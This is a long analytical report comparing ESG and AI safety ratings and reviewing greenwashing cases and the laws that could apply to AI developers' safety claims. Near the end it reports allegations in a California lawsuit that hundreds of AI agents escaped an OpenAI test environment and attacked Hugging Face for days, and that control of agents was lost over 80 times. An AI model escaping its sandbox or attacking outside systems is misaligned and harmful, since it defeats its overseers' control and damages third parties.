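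The ratings are 16 points apart. Four of those points come from scope, because only Rater B looks at lobbying, which lowers the company's score by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

The raters also disagree about emissions, perhaps because Rater A looks at the company's targets and Rater B at the tonnes it emits. To isolate the effect of this disagreement, the example gives both raters the same weights, using the midpoints of 0.5 for emissions and 0.4 for worker safety. The 20-point disagreement about emissions then accounts for 0.5 × 20 = 10 points of the gap, and worker safety adds nothing because the raters agree about it. The remaining two points come from the difference in weights, since Rater A gives more weight to emissions, the item on which it thinks the company does best.

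Doing this with real ratings took more work because each agency organizes its data differently. Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators that the agencies used and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water and child labour. Only ten categories appeared in all six ratings. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category, and their estimates explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the published ratings. Finally, they divided the differences between each pair of agencies' ratings into the three parts.

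On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The split varied a lot between pairs of raters. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which have the same owner and probably use similar data, while measurement accounted for 79% between Moody's and Refinitiv. With an alternative statistical method, scope was as important as measurement, so the ranking of those two is less certain than the finding that weight plays a small role.

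Investors who dislike an agency's weights can buy the underlying scores and apply different ones, and they can drop any category that seems irrelevant. Neither step helps if the agencies disagree about the facts. The agencies sometimes disagreed even about things anyone could look up. For example, their scores for whether the same person was both chair and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions.

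### When one impression colours every score

Some of the measurement disagreement followed a pattern. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others too, even where other agencies didn't. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists know it as the halo effect.

The researchers measured the rater effect by checking how well they could predict a category score from the company being rated and the agency rating it. The company alone explained 22% of the variation in scores, and the company and agency together explained 38%. The increase from adding the agency was almost as large when the researchers also took the category into account, so the rater effect explains about 15% of the variation.

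The cause is uncertain. Agencies may assign each analyst to a set of companies, so one person's general opinion of a company influences all its scores. Another possibility, which came up in the researchers' discussions with S&P Global, is that some agencies never give a good score on a question that a company left blank in their questionnaire, whatever its actual performance. A company that ignores questionnaires would then score badly in many categories at once.

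The rater effect also makes averaging ratings less useful. Random errors would tend to cancel out across several agencies, but an agency that is too generous to a company in every category raises that company's average in every category.

### More disclosure and more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. One likely reason is that raters with no information about a company make similar assumptions, whereas a long report gives them more to interpret differently. Raters may therefore disagree more about an AI developer that publishes a 200-page system card than about one that publishes a single page.

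This doesn't mean that companies should publish less. Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies report the same things in the same way, and that raters both explain their measurement methods and sort their data into common categories. But they don't want all agencies to use one method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard rating would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it. They also find that ESG scores contain some real information despite the noise.

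The EU has taken a similar approach. Since July 2026, a regulation adopted in 2024 has required firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU to get authorization from the EU's financial markets regulator. They must also publish information about their methods and keep their rating work separate from businesses such as consulting, but they can still choose what to measure and how. The AI ratings described below come from nonprofits, a university group and one individual, who decide how much to disclose.

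### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence until June 3 from public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks, and a 35-question survey of the companies.

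Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. In each domain they covered, the experts gave each company one grade and decided individually how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The December figures come from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition.

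| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03. If four reviewers had graded each domain, two or three of them could have caused this by each lowering one grade by one step. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions, so the change may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. xAI's fall of 0.52 is much harder to explain in these ways.

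Even that fall has more than one possible explanation. Five companies answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and they took the top five places. xAI had answered in every earlier edition but didn't this time. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also raise a company's score, because it gives reviewers evidence they can't find elsewhere and because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. This resembles the questionnaire problem in ESG ratings.

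Some of the other indicators reflect the institute's views about AI policy. One records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Someone who opposes such a ban would leave that indicator out. Others might think the Index should include more, such as environmental damage, which the institute lists among the harms its current-harms domain doesn't cover.

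Mistral, the French company in last place, objected to the approach as a whole. It told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that let customers download their models, adapt them and add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is reasonable, since a rater has to decide whether to give a developer credit for what its customers might do. But it doesn't explain all of Mistral's low score. Mistral promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework and still hadn't done so when SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management, checked in 2025.

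No company scored above D+ on existential safety, so even the highest-ranked developer falls well short of what these reviewers want.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates only safety frameworks. In the December 2025 version of its ratings, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

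Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored every company on the first three groups of criteria, and another scored every company on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Dividing the work by criteria rather than by company made it less likely that one researcher's general opinion of a company would affect all its scores.

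Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The score is 54% in their summary and 51% in their results because they use two different figures for risk analysis. Either way, companies could score much higher by adopting what their rivals already do.

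These scores are weak evidence of conduct. A company would score well for a detailed policy it ignored, and badly for a vague one despite excellent practices. xAI, for example, earned credit for its framework but released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

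SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The December scores are more useful for comparing raters because two other ratings also came out that December.

### Five companies in three rankings

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which counts what developers publish, also appeared in December 2025. Only five companies are in all three ratings. The table ranks just those five against one another.

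| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, can be worked out by hand. For each company, take the difference between its two ranks and square it. Then add up the squares and put the total into this formula, where n is the number of companies:

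Rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With five companies, this simplifies to 1 − (sum of squares ÷ 20). Between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, Anthropic and OpenAI keep the same rank, Google and xAI each move one place, and Meta moves two. The squares add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 6 ÷ 20 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.8 between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and 0.7 between SaferAI and the Transparency Index.

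Those figures are higher than the 0.54 for ESG ratings, but five companies are far too few to show that these raters agree more closely. Of the 120 ways to rank five companies, 14 have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any given ranking, so two raters ranking at random would agree this well about 12% of the time.

Small differences in score can also change the correlations. In the December edition of the AI Safety Index, xAI beat Meta by 0.07 points. If they had swapped places, the Safety Index's correlation with both other ratings would have been 0.9. On the Transparency Index, OpenAI beat Meta by only a few points. If Meta had been ahead, the correlations with that index would have been 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.8 and 0.7.

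Readers can learn more by asking why the raters disagree about a particular company. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index put Google almost a full grade ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe, while Google's relies more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also consider safety research and reports on individual models, where Google has more to show. Because the ratings differ in scope, both could be right.

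But scope can't be the whole explanation. The AI Safety Index has a separate domain for safety frameworks, whose four indicators follow SaferAI's categories. In December its reviewers gave Google a C+ in that domain and Meta a D+, a large gap, though SaferAI found almost none when it judged the same kind of document under the same headings. The reviewers may have read the documents differently or given the four headings different weights, and an outsider can't tell which.

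### What AI raters would have to publish

Berg and colleagues could break the disagreement between ESG raters into its sources because they had every agency's scores on individual indicators for hundreds of companies. That was enough data to estimate how each agency weighted its indicators. The same method wouldn't recover the weights behind grades for five AI developers on 37 indicators, because countless sets of weights would fit the published grades equally well.

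The raters would have to supply the weights. If two raters published their weights and their score for each indicator, anyone could repeat the mining example for a single developer, even without hundreds of others to compare it with. Someone would still have to sort the indicators into common categories, and people could disagree about how to do that.

SaferAI's ratings are easy to break down because it publishes both its weights and its individual scores. The Transparency Index is nearly as easy, since its yes-or-no indicators all count equally. The AI Safety Index is the hardest, because its reviewers grade whole domains rather than individual indicators. The institute could ask each reviewer to score every indicator and state the weight they gave it, then publish the results without names. Reviewers might dislike the extra work, and some might worry that companies would guess who gave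 which scores. Publishing the range of grades in each domain would be a smaller step, and would at least show where reviewers disagreed.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, publishes its weights, so readers can see how much each category contributes to a company's score. In July 2025 it scored seven companies in seven categories. Risk assessment counted for 27% of the total and planning for only 6%. Anthropic came first with an overall score of 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%.

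A reader who disagrees with those weights can replace them. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The order would change only in that Meta would tie with xAI for fourth place instead of ranking ahead of it. The weights mattered little here, as in the ESG ratings, so a reader who doubts the result should look first at the category scores, such as Anthropic's 3% for preparing for extreme security.

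### Agreement from shared sources

If all the raters agreed, it could be because they were right, but it could also be because they had relied on the same information. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence SaferAI collected. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and two safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre behind the Transparency Index. If SaferAI overlooked a paragraph in a company's framework, the Index's reviewers might never see it either.

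Almost all of these raters also depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A developer that writes thorough, well-organized documents would probably do well with every rater, even if its staff didn't follow them. Three ratings based on the same documents provide much less than three times the evidence of one.

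Credit rating agencies can agree and still be wrong, even when they know exactly what they want to predict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the major agencies gave their highest grade to many of the same mortgage securities, which later lost most of their value. Those losses showed that the ratings were wrong, but AI raters have no similar test because there is no agreed record of harm to compare their scores with. For now, the best substitute is to check whether highly rated developers keep their promises more often than others.

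Ratings can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in all three ratings. SaferAI had scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Two months later Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which weakened the pledge to pause, so the December score no longer applied to the policy in force.

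## How regulators and courts have judged environmental claims

A low rating may embarrass a company, but a regulator or court can make it withdraw a claim and sometimes pay a fine. Legal cases are also narrower than ratings, because a judge usually asks whether particular words misled the people who read them. A company can therefore lose over one advertisement despite a good environmental record, or win despite polluting heavily.

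### Words the EU no longer allows

The EU's Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, adopted in 2024, has applied since September 27, 2026. It adds to an older law against misleading advertising, under which an authority generally has to show that a claim was likely to affect what the average consumer bought. The new directive puts several kinds of environmental claim on a blacklist, and a blacklisted claim is illegal whether or not it would have changed anyone's choice. The blacklist covers:

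- generic claims such as "eco-friendly", unless the company can show officially recognized excellent performance, for example by holding the EU's own Ecolabel
- claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it
- sustainability labels with no certification scheme or public authority behind them
- claims that a product is "carbon neutral", or better for the climate, because the company bought offsets
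- boasts about something the law requires of every seller

A company can still make a generic claim if it explains the claim prominently in the same place. The directive treats "climate-friendly packaging" as generic, but it treats a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources as specific. Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that an airline can no longer advertise a carbon-neutral flight. The airline can still say that it pays for forest projects, as long as it doesn't suggest that they cancel out the flight's emissions.

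According to Segal (2026), in *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force*, a company that advertises a future target, such as a goal for 2050, needs a detailed, realistic and public plan with dated targets and the resources to carry it out. An independent expert has to verify the plan. This rule is not on the blacklist, so an authority still has to show that the advertised target was likely to influence buyers. The rule doesn't require the company to reach the target.

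Penalties under the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law vary by country. The underlying law requires a maximum fine of at least 4% of a company's whole annual turnover in the countries affected, but only in cross-border cases that national authorities pursue together. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, instead says that a company could be fined 4% of the related product's revenue in the country concerned. Authorities can also have products taken off the shelves.

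A second law, the Green Claims Directive, was meant to set out how companies prove their claims. Under the European Commission's 2023 proposal, a company would have needed scientific evidence for each specific claim, and an accredited verifier would have checked the claim before publication. Segal reports that the EU effectively paused the law in 2025 over its cost to small businesses and has not returned to it. Gros concludes that companies can no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove their claims are true.

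The directive that survived therefore deals better with vague words than with wrong numbers. A shampoo maker can't call its bottle "green", but it can print "70% recycled" without anyone checking the figure first. The older law still applies if the figure is false, but someone has to notice the error before the law can be enforced.

Courts in some countries had already set similar rules. In June 2024 Germany's highest civil court ruled against the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised its products as "climate neutral". The court held that the advertisement itself had to explain whether the company had cut its emissions or offset them. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a campaign group that often sues companies, welcomed the EU rules in *Neue EU-Richtlinie gegen Greenwashing* as confirmation of German case law.

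### Who has to produce the evidence

In the United States, advertisers need substantiation before they make a claim, meaning evidence they can produce on request. The FTC explains how this applies to environmental claims in its Green Guides, first issued in 1992 and revised in 2012. Under the guides, for example, a company should call a product "recyclable" without qualification only if at least 60% of its buyers have access to suitable recycling. The FTC opened another review of the guides in December 2022 and was still relying on them in court in December 2026.

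The guides are advice, so breaking them is not an offence. The FTC has to show that the claim itself was deceptive, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence unless it has already warned the company that the practice is illegal. In 2022 it used this power against the retailers Kohl's and Walmart, which had sold rayon textiles as environmentally friendly bamboo. They agreed to pay a combined $5.5 million.

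Britain's Competition and Markets Authority used to need a court to enforce consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company broke the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Its investigation of the fashion sellers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda, which began in July 2022 over vaguely labelled "eco" ranges, shows why it wanted this power. Twenty months later the companies promised to describe their clothes more precisely, without paying a fine.

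Canada put the burden of proof on companies in June 2024. Companies had to test a product's environmental benefits properly before advertising them. They also had to properly substantiate claims about the business itself, such as a net-zero target, "in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". Penalties could reach 3% of worldwide revenue, and from June 2025 private groups could ask permission to bring cases themselves. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, reacted by deleting nearly everything on its website, an example of greenhushing.

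Companies complained that the law didn't say which methodologies counted. The government announced in its November 2025 budget that it would loosen the rules, and a later amendment removed the reference to an international methodology and stopped private groups from bringing cases about company-wide claims. Companies still need proper substantiation, but they have more freedom to argue that their own method is good enough.

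The complaint had some merit, although accountants have established methods for counting a company's emissions. It would be much stronger for AI, because nobody has a settled method for showing that a model is safe. The duty to hold evidence would still be useful, since developers keep most of their test records private and outsiders would otherwise have to prove a claim false without them.

### Funds that held what they said they excluded

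Regulators have won some of their clearest victories over claims made to investors. Mercer, an Australian pension provider, offered "Sustainable Plus" options for members "deeply committed to sustainability". It said these options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels such as thermal coal. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) checked the options' holdings and found 15 alcohol companies, 19 gambling companies and 15 fossil fuel companies. Mercer admitted misleading the public, and in August 2024 a court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million.

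Vanguard's Australian arm sold an "ethically conscious" bond fund and said it screened the bonds' issuers, but about 74% of the fund by value had not been screened. The regulator, ASIC, didn't have to prove that any of the bonds came from an unethical company, because Vanguard had told investors that the issuers were screened. In September 2024 the court set the penalty at A$12.9 million.

A third fund, Active Super, fought its case. It had said it ruled out gambling, coal mining and oil from tar sands, and that Russian investments were "out" after the invasion of Ukraine. It held investments in all of these, partly through pooled funds run by other managers, and argued that these indirect holdings were different from direct ones. The judge thought an ordinary reader would not draw that distinction. Active Super had to pay A$10.5 million in March 2025.

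DWS, a German asset manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, made broader claims, calling itself a leader in ESG investing and saying that ESG was part of its "DNA". Its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, said publicly in 2021 that the company had exaggerated. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that DWS had told investors about specific rules for including ESG factors in its research but had not properly implemented them. DWS paid $19 million in September 2023 without admitting or denying the findings. Frankfurt prosecutors, who had searched DWS's offices in 2022, concluded that its public statements did not match reality and fined it €25 million in April 2025.

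All of these companies had described something they did or refused to do, and had records that an authority could demand. ASIC compared a list of exclusions with a list of holdings, so it didn't need to decide what makes an investment sustainable. The same approach would suit an AI developer's claim that outsiders test every model before release, because a court could decide whether the tests took place without deciding how dangerous the models were.

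Regulators can also penalise a company for what it leaves out. The drinks company Keurig told investors that tests with recycling facilities had confirmed that its coffee pods could be recycled, but did not mention that two of the largest American recycling companies had raised serious doubts about whether this was commercially feasible. Keurig paid the SEC $1.5 million in 2024. In Canada, it had paid a C$3 million penalty in 2022 for telling consumers that the pods were recyclable when few local programmes outside two provinces accepted them.

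### TotalEnergies in Paris

In May 2021 the French oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and launched a large advertising campaign that presented it as a major player in the energy transition with an ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. Three campaign groups sued in March 2022, and a Paris court ruled against the company on October 23, 2025. One of the groups describes the judgment as the first anywhere to punish a major oil company for deceiving consumers about its climate commitments (Notre Affaire à Tous' *Le droit de la consommation à l’épreuve du greenwashing climatique* (2026)).

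The court ruled against statements on TotalEnergies' website for households buying gas and electricity. It found that customers could think buying from the company helped the energy transition. The company had not mentioned that it was still expanding its oil and gas production, which conflicted with scientific advice on how to reach the climate goals it cited. The court gave TotalEnergies a month to remove the statements, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay, and ordered it to publish the ruling on its site. Each group that sued received €8,000.

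The campaigners lost much of the rest of their case. The court rejected their complaints about advertising for natural gas and biofuels because it did not consider those messages part of selling energy to consumers.

### BP, Exxon and Shell in New York

New York City sued BP, Exxon and Shell in April 2021 under its own consumer protection law. It objected to statements promoting particular fuels, which the companies said would keep engines cleaner and so reduce emissions. It also objected to statements promoting the companies' work on wind power, solar power and biofuels, on which the city said they spent very little compared with oil and gas. The city argued that the statements misled people by leaving out the harm that fossil fuels do to the climate, not that they were false.

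Judge Anar Rathod Patel of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, dismissed *The City of New York vs. Exxon Mobil Corp. et al* in January 2025. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on October 8, 2026, according to Law360's *Energy Companies' Win In NYC Greenwashing Suit Affirmed*.

Patel judged the omission by what a reasonable consumer would think. The city had wanted a standard from a 1977 case that protects even "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", and her choice made it much harder to prove that the omission was deceptive. The city had also argued that New Yorkers try to buy less fossil fuel because they know it causes climate change. Patel replied that the city "cannot have it both ways", since people can't be deceived by the omission of something they already know.

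Some of the quotations also looked different in context. The city complained that Shell advertised fuels that produce fewer emissions. In the full text, Shell said that its petrol cleans engine parts and that a clean engine produces fewer emissions.

The city's challenge to the statements about wind, solar power and biofuels failed for a different reason. The city's law covers only statements made "in connection with the sale" of consumer goods, and the city had not alleged that the companies sold these kinds of energy to New Yorkers. Patel noted that similar lawsuits had survived in Massachusetts and Vermont, where the laws cover misleading statements in business more generally. The city was also too late to challenge anything published before April 2018, which included Shell's statements about its fuels.

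### What separated the two rulings

Although the two courts ruled differently, both required a link between the statement and something for sale. TotalEnergies lost the case about statements on a website where households could buy energy, and won the case about advertising that had no such link.

The missing facts were also different. Everyone in the New York case accepted that the public knew burning petrol warms the planet. A household in France was much less likely to know whether its energy supplier planned to produce more oil and gas. An omission is therefore easier to prove if the missing fact concerns the company's own conduct and contradicts what the company has just said. By this reasoning, it would be hard to challenge an AI developer for leaving out the general risks of AI, but it might not be hard if the developer had left out a failed test of the model it was advertising.

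The courts also treated ambitions differently. The Paris court accepted that a stated ambition could mislead customers about what the company was doing now. Patel counted aspirations among the statements that the city could not challenge. Companies with similar promises have had mixed results elsewhere:

- The American arm of the meat company JBS advertised that it would reach net zero by 2040. New York State's attorney general sued, saying that it had no workable plan and intended to produce more meat. A judge dismissed the first version of the case, but JBS settled in November 2025 for $1.1 million and agreed to call net zero a goal instead of a pledge.
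- Italy's competition authority fined the online fashion seller Shein's European operator €1 million in August 2025. Among other things, it objected to Shein's promise to cut emissions by 25% by 2030 when its emissions had risen in both 2023 and 2024.

The Italian case was easier because Shein had set a numerical emissions target for 2030 and its emissions were rising, so the promise could be recognized as misleading before the deadline.

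### Praise too vague to punish

Patel also dismissed some of the fuel claims as puffery, including "Our Best Fuel Ever" and a picture of a mountain sunrise. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Doubt Oil Companies' Emissions Claims Were Misleading* (2026) describes puffery as exaggerated promotion that nobody can verify. The defence assumes that reasonable people don't rely on boasts, such as a café's claim to serve "the best coffee in town".

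A problem with New York's approach is that it rewards vagueness. A company that says its fuel cuts emissions by 5% can lose in court if the true figure is 2%, but it may be safe if it says that the fuel lets people "drive cleaner, smarter and longer". The EU, by contrast, now bans many environmental claims for being vague.

American law puts some limits on what counts as puffery. The Green Guides warn against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly" because consumers tend to read specific and far-reaching benefits into them, so surveys of how people understand a phrase can help show that it is more than puffery. The DWS cases show another limit. A line about a company's "DNA" would probably be puffery on its own, but DWS also described rules that its analysts were supposed to follow.

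"Safety is our highest priority" would probably count as puffery in New York too. A developer would take a much bigger risk by saying "We did not release this model until it had passed every test in our safety framework", because a court could check that claim.

Authorities can disagree about a claim even when it is specific and true. At the New York appeal hearing, one judge remarked that the fuels might not "meaningfully reduce emissions but they do reduce emissions", according to Bloomberg Law. In South Africa, TotalEnergies advertised a diesel with the words "Lower CO2 emissions" and had a test showing a 3.6% reduction in one Volkswagen model under specific conditions. Zandile (2026) explains in *What the TotalEnergies appeal ruling tells us about misleading environmental adverts* that the advertising industry's appeals committee accepted that the evidence existed, but ruled in August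 2026 that the claim could mislead. The committee's approach seems better for readers, who can't tell from "lower emissions" whether the reduction is 3% or 30%, or which cars it applies to.

### Small fines and slow cases

The table compares the main cases. For DWS, the time runs from the police search to the German fine; for the South African case, from the first ruling to the end of the appeal; and for the others, from the lawsuit to the penalty or final ruling listed.

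| Company | Who acted | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | Financial regulator | A$11.3 million | 17 months |
| Vanguard | Financial regulator | A$12.9 million | 14 months |
| Active Super | Financial regulator | A$10.5 million | 19 months |
| DWS (Germany) | Prosecutors | €25 million | 34 months |
| TotalEnergies (France) | Three campaign groups | Statements withdrawn; €8,000 to each group | 43 months |
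| BP, Exxon and Shell (New York) | City government | Dismissed | 65 months |
| TotalEnergies (South Africa) | Advertising industry's own regulator | Claim ruled misleading; no fine | 4 months |

Most of these sums are small for the companies involved. The German fine was about 0.9% of DWS's 2024 revenue of about €2.8 billion. TotalEnergies owed the three groups €24,000, about one minute's profit in 2024, when it made $15.8 billion. The order to withdraw the statements and publish the ruling probably mattered more to the company.

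To deter misleading claims, a fine also has to be large enough to offset the chance that a company is never penalized. Suppose a misleading claim earns a company €20 million and has a 10% chance of leading to a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed €200 million, eight times what DWS paid in Germany, for the company to lose money on average. The British maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover would be large enough to deter many companies if the regulator imposed fines close to it.

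The main exception is Volkswagen, which the FTC sued over its "clean diesel" advertising. By 2020 the company had repaid American car buyers more than $9.5 billion. The advertising was plainly false, and a separate test had exposed it. The victims were also clearer than in most cases of misleading claims, because each buyer had an identifiable car that Volkswagen could buy back or repair.

Delay weakens deterrence further, because most campaigns are over by the time a court rules. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court found 15 of 19 statements by the airline KLM misleading, but KLM had stopped using them, so the court ordered neither a ban nor a correction. The South African committee was far quicker than any of the courts. Industry bodies like it can't fine companies, but they can get an advertisement withdrawn while it is still running.

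Who brings the case also matters. ASIC could demand a fund's records before going to court. Campaign groups can sue only where the law allows it, as in France and Germany, and they usually have to rely on what the company has published. The DWS cases might never have started without an insider.

### The political retreat

Several governments have become less eager to pursue these cases. The EU has shelved the law on proving claims, Canada has softened its rule, and the SEC disbanded its team for climate and ESG cases in 2024. But Britain's regulator has gained powers, and the EU's ban on vague claims is in force. Lawyers for the supermarket chain Lidl and the consumer goods company P&G expect higher compliance costs and more risk of lawsuits, according to World IP Review's *Lidl and P&G counsel*.

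In 2020 the District of Columbia sued Exxon, BP, Shell and Chevron for misleading consumers about climate change, and a judge later let the case continue. *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the FTC took the companies' side in December 2026. The FTC is citing its own Green Guides in the companies' defence.

The FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* argues that the companies' image advertising is "classic" puffery and that their claims about "cleaner" fuels are properly qualified. It also says that a court should judge each advertisement by the impression it gives, and should not combine decades of messages. It argues that silence is deceptive only if it makes something the company said or implied misleading. This principle is reasonable, and the Paris judgment would arguably satisfy it, because TotalEnergies'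 silence about its expansion plans changed the meaning of what it told customers.

The brief could carry unusual weight because the District's own law tells judges to give "due consideration" to the FTC's interpretation of deception. The New York ruling, which the FTC now cites, may also help the companies. Before the appeal, the law professor Michael Gerrard predicted in Bloomberg Law's *NYC's Oil Deception Case Hinges on Reading of Ad Law* that a win there could help them in other deception cases. But the District's law is broader than New York City's and doesn't require a link to a particular sale. The two sides are still exchanging evidence, more than six years after the District filed the case.

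## Which laws reach AI safety claims

A developer that misleads people about safety could break several kinds of law. Consumer law protects its customers, securities law protects its investors, and a few new statutes deal with AI directly. The table shows the status of each in early December 2026.

| Law | Who can sue | Maximum penalty | Use against a frontier developer's safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|
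| US consumer law | FTC | Usually no fine for a first offence | No known case |
| California's unfair competition law | State and some local prosecutors; people and groups that lost money | $2,500 per violation in prosecutors' cases | One state lawsuit, undecided |
| US securities law | SEC and investors | Investors' losses, plus SEC fines | No known case |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
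| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not in force until January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine |

### Misleading customers

To win a deception case, the FTC has to show that a claim or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice, but it doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

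The FTC's closest precedent for AI safety claims is its case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapon scanners to schools and stadiums. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, later used to stab a student. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

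Schools bought those scanners to keep their own students safe. Someone who pays for a chatbot may not care in the same way whether it could help a stranger make a weapon, so the FTC might struggle to show that a false claim about that risk affected anyone's purchase. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of an FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers, but the agency has just argued in the oil companies' case that image advertising is puffery.

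States have their own consumer laws. California's law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under this law over the breach of Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI made misleading public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

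OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the breach (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This doesn't show that its earlier assurances were accurate, though it may be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue. Much will depend on the exact wording of those assurances. "We test models in isolated environments" could be true even if the isolation sometimes fails, but "our models cannot get out" would then be false.

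Bonta had the power to demand records before suing. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), but according to the complaint, the company handed over little that wasn't already public. He also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. That argument concerns the company's conduct rather than its statements, so he could win on it without any ruling on the safety claims.

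Even with a limit of $2,500 per violation, total penalties can be large because a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used the same California law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under this law, and they can sue only if they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this condition by spending its resources to counter the practice it objects to.

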